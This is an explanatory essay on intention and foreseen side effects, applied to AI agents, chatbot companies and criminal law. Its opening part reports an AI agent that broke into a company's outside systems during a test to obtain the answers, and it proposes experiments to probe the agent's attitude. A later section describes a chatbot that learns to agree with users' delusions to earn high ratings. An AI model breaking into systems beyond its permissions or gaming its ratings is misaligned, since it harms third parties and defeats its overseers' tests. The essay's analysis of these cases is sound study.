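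An intrusion like this can also force a company to spend time on investigation and repairs, and it can interrupt services that customers rely on. These harms would not help anyone find the answers to a test, so they were probably side effects. The agent might have *accepted* them, meaning that it foresaw them and judged that its goal justified them. Or it might have *ignored* them, either because it never considered them or because it gave them no weight.

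Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by repeating the task with sealed copies of the systems, so that nobody was at risk. The example in the table is an interruption to the company's service.

| Change to the task | If the agent intends the interruption | If it accepts it reluctantly | If it ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally easy ways in, only one of which interrupts the service | Chooses the one that interrupts it | Chooses the harmless one | Has no consistent preference |
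| The harmless way in takes more work | Chooses the one that interrupts the service | Does some extra work to avoid the interruption | Chooses the easier one |
| The agent gets the answers, but the service keeps running | Tries again to interrupt it | Stops | Stops |
| A file makes it clear that customers depend on the service | Carries on | Looks harder for a harmless way in | Carries on if it gives the harm no weight, but may change course if it had not foreseen it |

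The first column assumes that interrupting the service is a goal in itself for the agent. If the agent had to interrupt the service to reach the answers, the interruption would be a means, and no equally good plan would avoid it. The researchers would then have to make the interruption fail *before* the agent had the answers and see whether the agent tried again.

All of this depends on what the agent believed. It was in a test and may have thought the outside systems were part of the exercise, in which case it did not foresee harm to a real company. Researchers could extend the method of Anthropic's edited transcript by varying how strong the evidence was that the systems belonged to someone else. An agent that stopped as soon as the evidence was clear would have been mistaken about its situation, while one that carried on would be more like Ben after he found the family.

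Axios reports that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the original test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Like the terror bomber's co-pilot, a guardrail can prevent a harm without changing what the agent is trying to do. Leaving the guardrails on would therefore be a good way to test whether a product is safe, but it could hide the dispositions that researchers need to see.

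OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the headings of its explanation. This suggests another experiment: let the agent report that it can't solve a problem by permitted means. If it reports this when doing so doesn't lower its score, but breaks in when reporting would, then it prefers breaking in to losing points. Researchers could vary the penalty to measure how many points it would give up to spare the company. As with Ben's fee, this would measure the agent's reluctance, not whether it was aiming at the harm.

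An agent would probably not behave the same way every time the task was repeated. It might choose the harmless way in on seventy runs out of a hundred and the other way on the rest. If its choice varied with something relevant, such as how clear the risk was, that would help to show what the agent gives weight to. If its choice varied with trivial changes of wording, the agent might have no settled attitude to the harm, in which case there would be no single answer to whether it had accepted or ignored the harm.

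## How people attribute intention for side effects, to humans and to AI

Most people who hear about an accident like the Hugging Face break-in will decide, without running any experiments, what the AI system or its developer meant to do. Philosophers and psychologists have studied such judgements for over twenty years, mainly with a story about a company chairman.

### The chairman

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits. In one version it will also harm the environment, and in the other it will also help the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the effect on the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead, with the predicted effects.

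Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the help said he helped it intentionally. This is surprising because in both stories the chairman foresees the side effect and says he doesn't care about it.

Knobe found the same pattern in a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill and cares only about capturing the hill. When the order moved the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77% of readers said he put them there intentionally, but only 30% said he intentionally moved them out of danger when the order had that effect. Across the two experiments, people gave the agent an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the effect was bad, but only 1.4 for praise when it was good.

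The difference between the harm and help stories is known as the Knobe effect. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) repeated the chairman experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even larger gap, with 90.5% calling the harm intentional and 7.5% the help. But *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect* (Rasouli Manesh) found no such effect among 416 Iranian students who read sixteen different stories. Each story had only 26 readers, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. A difference as large as the German one would have been hard to miss, so either the stories or the population must have affected the result.

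In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe later asked some readers of the harm story whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 87% said yes. He asked others whether it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment, and only 29% said yes. Nobody answered both questions, but if the two groups were alike, at least 58% of people would say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and deny that harming it was his intention. That estimate is rough, because only 32 people read the harm story. Still, it matches how most people react to the two sentences about Ben, and it suggests that the Simple View does not describe how people ordinarily talk.

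### Why the harm seems intentional

Knobe's own explanation is that moral judgement is part of how people apply the concept of intentional action. Seeing that the effect is bad makes them more willing to say the chairman brought it about intentionally. On this view, they aren't making a mistake, because the concept works that way.

Others think that people want to blame the chairman and choose their words accordingly. Adams and Steadman, two of Knobe's early critics, pointed out that "he didn't do it intentionally" usually sounds like an excuse. Someone might therefore say "intentionally" just to avoid excusing the chairman. Researchers still disagree about what respondents mean, and *The Side-Effect Effect and “Intentionally”* (2026) lists blame, criticism and signalling that someone has broken a norm among the rival interpretations.

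Knobe tried to answer Adams and Steadman with a test that avoids the word "intentionally". People use "in order to" only for things done intentionally, so nobody would say that a man who trips on his way to the fridge tripped *in order to* get a beer. Knobe asked 77 people how a sentence about the chairman sounded, from −3 (wrong) to +3 (right). "The chairman harmed the environment in order to increase profits" scored 0.6 on average, and the same sentence with "helped" scored −1. The wish to blame is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because saying that a sentence sounds odd doesn't excuse anybody. But 0.6 is barely above the middle of the scale, which suggests that people were much less comfortable with this sentence than with the word "intentionally".

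Badness and blame also fail to predict people's answers in other stories. Ndubuisi and Byrne (2013), in *Intentionality and choice*, collect several examples from earlier experiments:

- A town planner's programme to clean up toxic waste puts people out of work. People think the unemployment is bad but not intentional.
- A chairman raises profits in one branch of his company at the expense of another branch. People think he harms the second branch intentionally, though they don't think the harm is bad.
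- A dentist hurts a patient during necessary surgery. People think he causes the pain intentionally, but they don't blame him.
- A drunk driver loses control and injures a family. People blame him but don't think he injured them intentionally.

The drunk driver is weak evidence against the blame theory, because his loss of control is an obvious reason to deny that he acted intentionally, however much people blame him. The other three examples are stronger evidence. They show that morality can't be the whole explanation, though it may still be relevant to the original story.

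A third explanation is that people respond to the attitude the chairman expresses. Most people would have some qualms about damaging the environment, so a man who says he doesn't care at all seems unusually willing to do it. Saying he doesn't care about a benefit shows much less about him. *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (Guglielmo and Malle, 2010) reports six studies that support this explanation. In the first four, people's judgements depended on how much the agent seemed to desire the effect, whether or not the action was a moral matter. In the last two, people who could choose between several descriptions of what the agent did rarely chose "intentionally" for a bad side effect, and distinguished it from "knowingly".

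This suggests that some of Knobe's result comes from how he asked the question. People who could only answer yes or no had no way to say that the chairman knew what he was doing but wasn't trying to do it. But choosing one description doesn't mean rejecting the other, and the same is true of the similar result that Nolte and colleagues found for "decided". And if people are responding to the chairman's indifference, their answers aren't about what he was trying to do.

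Ndubuisi and Byrne favour an explanation based on choice. A programme that makes money but harms the environment presents a dilemma, so readers easily imagine the chairman turning it down. When the programme makes money and helps the environment, there is no dilemma, and few readers imagine him doing so. The chairman is equally free to say no in both stories, but to them he seems to be making more of a choice in the harmful one.

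Ndubuisi and Byrne's first experiment, with 60 students, replaced the greedy chairman with the head of a charity who wants to save people from starvation. The students still rated harm to the environment as more intentional than help, so the effect can't be due to the chairman's selfish goal. In the second experiment, the chairman said "I have no desire to affect the environment" instead of saying that he didn't care. When he switched to a new programme, students again rated the harm as more intentional, which suggests that the callous wording isn't essential either. When he stayed with an old programme, the difference was not statistically significant. Ndubuisi and Byrne think this is because doing nothing seems less like a choice. But they analysed the answers of only 36 students, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The town planner is also a problem for their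 theory, because she faces a clear dilemma and people still say she causes unemployment unintentionally.

On Peet's contrastive view, people can be right to say both that the chairman intends to harm the environment and that he doesn't. This is because he intends to harm it rather than lose the profits, but does not intend the harm outright.

Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that the strength of the effect varied with gender, migration background and whether the respondent was a manager. They infer that there is almost certainly no single explanation, but a single cause could also produce this variation if it were stronger in some groups than in others. The conflicting examples are a better reason to think that several of these explanations are partly right.

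### When the agent is a robot or an AI system

*You Did That on Purpose!* tested for the Knobe effect with a human, a humanoid robot and a more human-like android. The effect appeared for the human and the android, but not for the humanoid robot. None of the existing explanations it tested accounted for the effect for the android.

Other experiments measure judgments of knowledge, desire and blame instead of intentional action. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told 513 people about Jarvis, who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Across versions, Jarvis was a human employee, a company, or an AI robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, and in others heavy rain diluted it and nobody was hurt.

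People thought the action was about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution made by far the largest difference. When Jarvis knew, people agreed that the robot "knew he would pollute the groundwater" about as much as they did for the human and the company. They seemed to mean this literally, because they were no more willing to say that the robot merely "had information" about the pollution. But average agreement that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the groundwater was below the midpoint of the scale for all three agents. Stuart and Kneer did not ask about intention directly, but these answers suggest that people saw the pollution as a foreseen side effect.

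When Jarvis knew about the pollution, people blamed the robot *less* if residents fell ill than if nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people want to find a human to hold responsible when there are victims.

People also consider what a robot can understand. Kneer and Stuart's *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* reports a second experiment, with 347 people, that used three versions of the robot. Each version was aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater. The simplest had no concept of pollution or human health. The second had both concepts and could form hypotheses about people's mental states, and the third also had something like emotions. People were much less inclined to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it less. This is reasonable, since a system with no concept of health can hardly foresee an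 illness. Adding emotions made no further difference.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that people shift blame from a company to its robot as the robot becomes more sophisticated, but the difference in blame narrowly missed statistical significance. People did think the company acted more recklessly and more wrongly when it used the simplest robot.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) compared judgements of an AI system with judgements of its user. In their story, the AI makes money by hacking bank accounts. They varied who chose the goal and who chose the hacking, and about 160 people rated each agent from 0 to 100.

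| Who chose what | Caused the losses (AI / user) | Blame (AI / user) | Could foresee the losses (AI / user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| User told the AI to make money; AI chose hacking | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

When the AI chose the harmful method, people blamed it more than the user, but they blamed humans who made such a choice even more. In the reversed scenario, where an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack accounts, the person's average blame score was 94 and the AI's was about 25.

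Carro and Lagnado think that assumptions about intention help explain the scores, but they didn't ask people to rate intention. The hacking was also how the AI got the money, not a side effect. So the experiment shows how people divide responsibility for a harmful means, and only suggests what they would say about harm that an AI system merely expected.

In a further study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. One developer discovered in testing that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. The other never ran the tests. People gave the two developers similar ratings for causing the losses and for blame, although only the first knew about the danger. The comparison is imperfect because only the first developer's user asked for the hacking, but it suggests that people may not treat a company much more leniently for failing to test its system.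 People also seem to judge organisations much as they judge individuals. *The Group Knobe Effect* indicates that whether a side effect is good or bad influences how willing people are to attribute intentions to groups.

### From what people say to what is so

These surveys are good evidence about what words mean. If nearly everyone says the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, a theory on which the ordinary word "intentionally" never applies to side effects is probably wrong. The philosopher Alfred Mele had defended such a theory and gave it up in response to Knobe's paper. Knobe cautions that ordinary language is not the final authority, since people might be mistaken when they call side effects intentional.

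The surveys are much poorer evidence about what any particular agent intends. Knobe told his respondents what the chairman knew and wanted, so they only had to decide how to describe the case. Nobody can stipulate what a real AI system knows and wants, and a survey of people who have never tested the system can't reveal it.

People are usually good at working out each other's intentions, but they have had a lifetime of practice with humans, who share most of their needs and reactions, and this skill may not carry over to AI systems. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe a classic film of moving triangles and circles in which viewers saw characters chasing and fleeing from each other. They argue that people can attribute intentions to a conversational system out of their own habits of interpretation, whatever the system's capacities.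 Such habits would have misled almost anyone who watched the first CoinRun agent collect its coins about the agent's goal.

People's answers also change with details that have no bearing on an agent's intentions, such as how much a robot looks like a person. In one of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, describing the AI as a language model connected to a separate tool reduced the average blame people gave the user from 50 to 28, although the user had given the same innocent instruction. People may still be right when they say that an AI system intended something, but their agreement adds little to the evidence from testing the system.

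The surveys can help predict how the public and juries will talk about such cases. *Decoding Guilty Minds* points out that jurors have to decide what a defendant was thinking months or years earlier, and that researchers know little about how they do it. Jurors also hear evidence and discuss it with each other, unlike survey respondents who read a short story, so any prediction is tentative. But the wording of the question is likely to matter a great deal. If a poll found that 80% of people thought a company had intentionally harmed its users, many of them might mean only that the company knew about the harm and went ahead, not that it was trying to harm them.

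## Whether developers intend the harms they expect

Whether an AI company was trying to harm its users depends on what it expected, what it planned, and what it would have done in other circumstances.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (abnormal elation or agitation). Hilbert applies this share to 900 million weekly users and gets 630,000 people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* uses an earlier figure of 800 million and gets about 560,000. OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people showing these signs but kept the product available.

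### What the estimate measures

These totals count people who may be in crisis, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been ill even if they had never used a chatbot, and OpenAI points out that mental distress occurs in every society. The estimate may also be too high. OpenAI's detection system can't find most of the real cases without raising some false alarms, which can outnumber the real cases when a condition is rare. If one user in 10,000 were in crisis, and the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others, there would be about ten false alarms for every real case.

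Hilbert omits the words "possible signs" from his quotation and uses the number to argue that AI does harm on a large scale. He adds that any report of AI harm is a minimum, because nobody tracks all of it. That may be true of harms, but an estimate of symptoms could be too high or too low. A chatbot might make a delusion worse by agreeing with it, make no difference, or persuade someone to see a doctor. To find out how often each happens, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

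A company could still reasonably expect some harm. OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The earlier version responded as the company wanted 27% of the time, and the updated version 92%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models often handle them badly, so the failure rates are not typical, and a bad response doesn't always hurt anyone. But when hundreds of thousands of people may be in crisis and some get bad responses, a few will probably end up worse off. Suppose a company in this position expects this and keeps its chatbot available anyway.

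### Is the harm part of the plan?

On Bratman's planning theory, the company does not intend the harm. Its staff don't have to work out how to make anyone's crisis worse, and they are free to adopt any fix that would prevent one. If the crises stopped, they wouldn't try to restart them. They count the crises and look for patterns only to reduce the number. In this respect, the company is like Ben.

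Other harms might be a means to a developer's goals. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Someone who depends on a chatbot will probably use it more and may be more willing to pay for it. If a company designed its chatbot to make people dependent for this reason, it would intend their dependence, even if it regretted that they neglected their friends. OpenAI says that it trains its models to encourage relationships with other people, and it estimates that an update reduced undesirable responses related to emotional attachment by about 80%.

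Harm also comes closer to being a means when a company releases a product partly to learn from its failures. Hilbert quotes several AI executives and companies who describe studying and improving their systems in public use. A company with this plan needs to see its chatbot respond badly to real people, but it would learn just as much if the bad responses hurt no one. So it may intend the failures without intending the harm. Under Quinn's revision of double effect, the harm would still be harder to justify than an ordinary side effect, because the company exposes people to it by using them in an experiment.

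On Peet's contrastive view, if the company seriously considered delaying its next version until it was safer, and decided against it, then it intends to release the product with the harm *rather than* delay. It does not intend to release the product with the harm rather than an equally profitable version without the harm. Many alternatives fall between these two, such as a safer version that earns 1% less, and we can't tell from the release alone how the company would choose among them.

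Peet counts an effect as intended only if the agent has seriously considered it. A company that measures crises and discusses them may therefore intend the harm rather than delay, while a rival that refuses to measure them does not. Blaming companies only for what they intend in this sense would be a mistake, because they could then avoid blame by not looking for harm. The people Carro and Lagnado surveyed seem to have avoided this mistake, since they were not lenient toward a developer that skipped its safety tests.

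### Evidence about what a company would do

Researchers can give a language model the same choice a hundred times with small changes, but they can't do this with a company. They have to rely on the choices the company has already faced and on records of why it decided as it did.

OpenAI has adopted several inexpensive safeguards for users in mental health crises. It consulted more than 170 clinicians, made crisis hotlines easier to reach, moved sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It estimates that undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations fell by 65%. The estimate relies on OpenAI's own definition of a good response, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the changes are good evidence that OpenAI was not trying to cause these crises, since a company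 that needed them to happen would have had a reason not to add safeguards.

The changes are weaker evidence that OpenAI cared about the people involved, because a company worried only about lawsuits and bad publicity might have made them too. Knowing whether OpenAI also adopts safeguards that outsiders will never hear about would help distinguish the two motives.

Fixes that lower revenue give better evidence of intent. The Decoder describes OpenAI as balancing safety against intense pressure to grow and to turn users into paying customers. How much revenue a company would give up to prevent a crisis measures its reluctance, but not whether the harm was a means to its goals. Suppose a chatbot's memory for personal details makes it more useful but also makes some people dependent, and an update removes the dependence without making the chatbot less useful. A company that added the memory to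 make people dependent would look for another way to do so, while a company that added it because it was useful would have no reason to, even if revenue dipped slightly.

A company that is reluctant to cause harm will investigate after a warning, while an indifferent one will carry on as before. A company might also stop collecting the data, which would suggest that it already has a good idea of what it would find. OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Outsiders can judge how serious OpenAI is about this commitment by seeing whether it ever delays a model that does badly on these tests.

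Hilbert thinks published safety scores already show companies making commercial choices. On a child-safety benchmark called KORA, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8% for avoiding emotional grooming and manipulation. GPT-5.2 scored 90%, but GPT-5.4, released three months later, scored 77%. GPT-5.2's score shows that a much safer model was possible by the end of 2025. The later drop could have been an accident rather than a decision to trade safety for profit, because changes to a model often have effects its developers didn't want. To tell which it was, we would need to know whether OpenAI saw the lower score before the release and what it would have cost to fix.

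### Harm that is certain in total but unlikely for each person

The company is nearly certain that somebody will be harmed, but it would be surprised if any particular user were. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer of an ordinary die chooses the odds but not the result of any throw. Suppose something bad happens whenever someone throws the same number five times in a row. The chance of this in five throws is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. (Hilbert gives 0.01%, which is roughly the chance for one particular number.) If 900 million people each throw a die five times, nearly 700,000 will get such a run.

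The manufacturer can be sure that its product will harm someone without intending that harm. Otherwise, anyone who builds a busy road would intend the deaths that eventually happen on it. Someone can also intend harm when the risk to each person is small. A poisoner who slips one lethal tablet into a shipment of a million intends to kill somebody, although each customer is almost certain to be safe. The poisoner differs from the road builder in planning for someone to die, though the probabilities could be the same for both.

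A company can more easily overlook the harm it is accepting when that harm is spread across many small decisions. If it makes a thousand small changes to its chatbot and expects each to harm one person a year, every change may look too trivial to discuss. This is a corporate version of the mistake that Bratman called Divide and Ignore. At some point the company has to consider the thousand people together.

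The risk also varies greatly between users. Someone who tells a chatbot that aircraft are stealing her thoughts is in much more danger than someone who asks it for a recipe. Once the company's system has flagged her conversation, she is no longer an unknown member of a large group, and the company can help her specifically. Hilbert suggests that a clear warning might shift responsibility for a rare result from the designer to the user. That seems fair for dice, but a person who is losing touch with reality is in a poor position to act on a warning.

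### Can a company intend anything?

Companies are made up of people, so perhaps only the people have intentions. Enoch (2007), in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State*, sees no obstacle in principle to states and corporations having mental states if functionalism is right, since they have ways of making decisions and their decisions can be consistent over time. But if a mental state requires conscious experience, France would have no mental states, because there is presumably nothing it is like to be France, and the same would be true of OpenAI.

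On the functionalist view, a company's attitudes can differ from those of everyone in it. Suppose three directors vote on whether the crises are serious, whether a proposed fix would work, and whether to delay a release until the fix is ready. Each thinks a delay is justified only if the crises are serious and the fix would work.

| | Are the crises serious? | Would the fix work? | Should we delay? |
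|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The board has voted that the crises are serious and that the fix would work, but also that the company should not wait for it. No director holds all three of these views. If the company's procedures treat each vote as settled, the company has knowingly accepted a serious harm that it thinks it could prevent, even though nobody on the board has done so.

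Conversely, an executive might privately hope that users become dependent without the company intending it. His hope becomes part of the company's plan only if it shapes what the company does, for example through a bonus scheme that rewards staff for the hours lonely users spend online. In one respect, Duff's failure test is easier to apply to companies than to people, because companies often write down in advance what they will count as success. A target that can be met only by making people dependent is strong evidence that the company intends to make them so.

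Enoch suspects that people often decide first that a state is responsible for something and only then attribute an intention to it. This probably applies to companies too. If he is right, saying that a company "intended" a harm may be a way of blaming it rather than a separate reason to blame it.

### When the AI makes its own choices

Suppose a company trains its chatbot to get high ratings, and the chatbot learns to agree with people's delusions because users rate agreement highly. Nobody at the company chose this result. Hilbert argues that the company is still responsible, because people made deliberate choices at each of five layers.

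| Layer | What people decide | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system should optimise | The company chooses user ratings |
| Training | Which data and corrections to use | It decides whether to correct responses that support delusions |
| Deployment | Who can use the system, and with what safeguards | It makes the chatbot available to the public, including people in crisis |
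| Use | What to ask | A user describes a delusion |
| Duty of care | Whether to watch for harm and put it right | The company counts crises and decides what to change |

Each actor's responsibility depends on how specifically they intended the result and on how well they could foresee it. Hilbert thinks a system's behaviour always traces back to human intentions, however indirectly, unless the system replaces its objective with one that doesn't derive from any human's. He says no existing system can do this.

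The layers are a good guide to whom we should question, since people made decisions at each one. But people also had intentions when they made every hammer and bridge, and that doesn't make the manufacturer responsible for everything that happens. The theory must also explain why a company that intended an *objective* has to answer for a *result* it didn't intend. Hilbert's explanation is that people are liable if their deliberate choices made this kind of result a foreseeable risk.

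Responsibility therefore depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. Suppose two companies train chatbots to get high ratings. One has no way of knowing that this will encourage delusions, while the other knows from a report that it will. They intend the same thing, but the second is far more responsible for what happens. Hilbert also cites Anscombe's remark that people cannot pretend not to intend the means they choose. That remark doesn't support his argument about side effects, and Anscombe herself defended the moral distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm.

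Hilbert concedes that hardly anyone intends a chatbot's harmful responses. His conclusion that companies should be held responsible for them is plausible, but it would be clearer if it were limited to harms that companies could foresee and reduce. He discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

A developer does not automatically intend the methods its AI system chooses. If a lender tells a debt collector to do whatever it takes, expecting him to use violence, then the lender intends him to use violence if necessary. If the lender forbids violence and the collector uses it anyway, the lender does not intend it, though he may still be at fault for hiring a man known for violence. A developer's instructions and expectations matter in the same way. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law can recognise intention in artificial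 agents while keeping humans responsible. If this is right, holding people to account does not require tracing every intention back to a person.

### Accident or misuse?

AI safety researchers often divide possible catastrophes into *misuse*, where someone uses an AI system to do harm, and *accidents*, where a system does harm that nobody wanted. The users in the chatbot example are not misusing anything, so the harm to them would count as an accident. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects to describing existential risks, which include human extinction, in this way. He writes in the discussion under his post that "a known side-effect is not an accident." He thinks the word "accident" makes an obvious risk that people didn't take seriously sound unpredictable.

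Steven Byrnes replied that people are often blamed for accidents. If a man drives with his eyes closed on a dare and crashes into a shop, the crash is an accident and also his fault. Byrnes also wanted to keep a simple way to say that an AI system might kill everyone without its makers wanting it to, because newcomers tend to assume the danger comes from people who want to do harm. Rohin Shah added that the word "accident" can even lead people to assign blame when a product fails, as it did after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

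When Rob Bensinger proposed asking whether the developers *intended* the bad result, Krueger asked whether this meant that they sought it or only that they could predict it. Krueger was right to ask, because this ambiguity explains much of the disagreement. Byrnes uses "accident" to mean that nobody was aiming at the harm, while Krueger takes it to mean that nobody saw the harm coming. In the chatbot example, nobody was aiming at the harm, but it was foreseen. "Foreseen side effect" is a less familiar phrase, but it conveys both facts.

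Krueger prefers to talk about *structural* risk, which arises from developers' circumstances, such as competition that rewards them for being less careful. Shah worried this might suggest that no particular person or company had done anything wrong. Krueger agreed this was a good point, but thought the alternative would lead people to overlook the incentives and simply tell developers to take more care.

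Both worries apply to chatbots. A company might say that if it withdrew its product, users in crisis would turn to a less careful rival. If true, this is a serious argument against withdrawing the product, but it does not excuse leaving out a cheap safeguard that would not drive anyone away.

### How much the intention matters

One traditional version of double effect, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires an agent to avoid even an unintended harm if the good effect can be achieved without it. A company that leaves out an effective and nearly free safeguard violates this requirement. If no such safeguard is left, the benefits must still justify the remaining harm. A chatbot's help to millions of people could count for a lot, but the company's profit, like Ben's fee, counts for much less.

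Roughley argues in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’* that the distinction between intending a harm and accepting it has no moral importance of its own. He agrees that the distinction is real, but thinks people who rely on double effect confuse judgements about what an agent may do with those about how responsible the agent is and how good or bad the agent's attitudes are.

He thinks responsibility depends on control. Unless someone is compelled to act, the more probable she thinks a result of her action is, the more it depends on her, whether or not it was her reason for acting. Intended harms seem worse partly because people usually aim at things they have a fair chance of achieving, whereas a side effect can have any probability. But a chatbot company may be more confident that some of its users will come to harm than that it will ever make a profit.

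Statistical harm is a problem for this proposal because the probability of a result depends on how we describe it. The company is almost certain to harm someone but very unlikely to harm any particular user. A small company that offers the same chatbot to 1,000 people may think it unlikely that it will harm anyone. If we go by the probability of harming someone, the large company is far more responsible for each of its victims than the small one would be if it harmed a user, although both exposed every user to the same risk. It seems better to ask how many people a company expects to harm and how far it could reduce that number. This keeps Roughley's emphasis on control without relying on the probability of a single result.

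Roughley judges attitudes separately, and he thinks indifferent acceptance can be worse than reluctant intention. Suppose researchers at one company reluctantly decide to upset a dozen users to learn which responses calm people down, while another company ignores thousands of crises because it doesn't care about them. Only the first company intends to cause distress, but most people would rather trust it with a vulnerable relative. Roughley is right that a company's intention is not always the best guide to what it would do in other situations.

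Knowing whether a company intends a harm can still help a regulator choose a remedy. A company that causes the harm as a side effect may be willing to stop once it has a cheap enough way to do so, but one that makes its money through the harm has a reason to work around every safeguard.

Enoch argues that the distinction between intending and foreseeing harm has no importance in itself when applied to the actions of states, whatever importance it has for individuals. He supports this partly by considering which questions are appropriate to ask when making a decision. For example, an official who knows how many people will die under each of two policies might also ask how many of them would be killed by *him*. Enoch thinks this question is inappropriate, particularly when the state is acting.

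A company with 900 million weekly users is like a state in some ways, since it sets policies for strangers and knows the results mainly as statistics. If two versions of its chatbot would do equal harm, it would be odd for a manager to choose between them by asking which harm was a side effect. But it would be appropriate for her to ask whether the company was making money from people's dependence. A company can also decide not to sell a product, whereas a state usually can't avoid having a policy on matters such as public safety. So Enoch's argument supports doubts about the distinction between intended and foreseen harm for some corporate decisions, but not all.

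Delegating these conversations to an AI system at all may also be objectionable. If a human counsellor encouraged a client's delusion, the client could say the counsellor had wronged her. If a chatbot has no moral duties, it cannot wrong her, but the people who decided to offer it to her did wrong her if they could reasonably have made it safer. If they took every reasonable precaution, perhaps nobody wronged her. Even then, she has a stronger claim to compensation than someone struck by lightning, because the company exposed her to the risk for its own benefit.

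A company can train a chatbot to behave as though it had duties, as OpenAI does with its detailed guides to good and bad responses. Someone might still object that the chatbot does not understand why a person's despair matters and has no scruples about getting things wrong. This is more troubling in a machine that talks to people considering suicide than in one that sorts recycling. The objection has some force, but a chatbot that was reliably better than the available human help at keeping people alive would still be worth using.

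## Foreseen harm and intent in law

Courts have to rule on foreseen harms whether or not philosophers agree about them. A standard legal example, which Ashton also uses, is a man who plants a bomb to destroy a plane in mid-flight so that he can collect the insurance on its cargo, knowing that the explosion will kill everyone on board. Like Ben, he acts for the money and expects the deaths as a side effect. Almost no lawyers think this should save him from a murder conviction, but they disagree about whether he is guilty because he intended the deaths or because knowingly killing people is just as bad.

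### Why foresight is often enough

One argument for treating foresight as enough for intent is about blame. In *Hyam*, an English murder case from the 1970s that Duff discusses, Lord Diplock saw no legal difference between acting in order to cause a harm and acting while knowing full well that the harm is likely, because he thought both involve a willingness to produce it.

Another argument is that what someone knew is often easier to prove than what he intended, as CALI's *Intent*, a chapter of an American textbook on civil wrongs, points out. Prosecutors can show that the bomber knew the flight was full. If only his aim counted, he could try to escape conviction by inventing a harmless one.

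Counting every foreseen harm as intended would go too far. A surgeon may operate on a dying patient knowing that the operation will probably kill him. In Hyam v DPP, Lord Hailsham thought it absurd to say that she intends to kill him. So a rule based on foresight has to specify how likely a harm must seem to count as intended.

Jeremy Bentham introduced the terms that lawyers still use. He called a consequence *directly* intentional when the prospect of producing it helped cause the person to act, and *obliquely* intentional when the person foresaw it as likely but that prospect did not help cause the act. The bomber directly intends to destroy the plane and collect the money, and he obliquely intends the deaths. Bentham's account of direct intention is close to Bennett's view of intention. According to Duff, Bentham counted both kinds as intention because he saw no crucial moral difference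 between them. Lawyers now usually reserve "oblique intention" for results that a person foresees as virtually certain, which is narrower than Bentham's "likely".

### How English law arrived at virtual certainty

English judges took almost forty years to settle on that level of certainty. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury. *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a decision of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, reviews the earlier attempts to say what that intention involves.

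In *Smith* (1961), a driver trying to avoid arrest drove off with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman died. The Lords ruled that foreseeing death or serious injury as likely was enough for murder, and that Smith counted as foreseeing whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. Parliament reversed the second rule in 1967, so juries must now decide what the defendant himself intended or foresaw.

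In *Hyam*, a woman set fire to her romantic rival's house, killing the rival's children. The Lords upheld her murder conviction by three votes to two, but the three judges in the majority disagreed about how probable the harm had to seem. One required high probability, another thought probability was enough, and the third required only a serious risk.

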